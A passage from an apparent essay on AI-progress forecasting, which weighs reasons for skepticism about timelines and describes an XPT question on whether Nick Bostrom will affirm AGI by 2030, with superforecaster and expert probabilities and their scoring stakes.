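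Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop are a good example of such a reason. A general belief that AI progress is always slower than people say is not one, because it proved wrong when forecasters applied it to the olympiad, FrontierMath and open problems. People who relied on that belief should bring their AGI dates forward, while people who relied on an argument about chips, experiments or missing training data have less reason to change theirs.

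The XPT will provide a more direct test in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The experts will beat the superforecasters by 3.2 bits on that question if he does, but will lose by only about an eighth of a bit if he doesn't, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.
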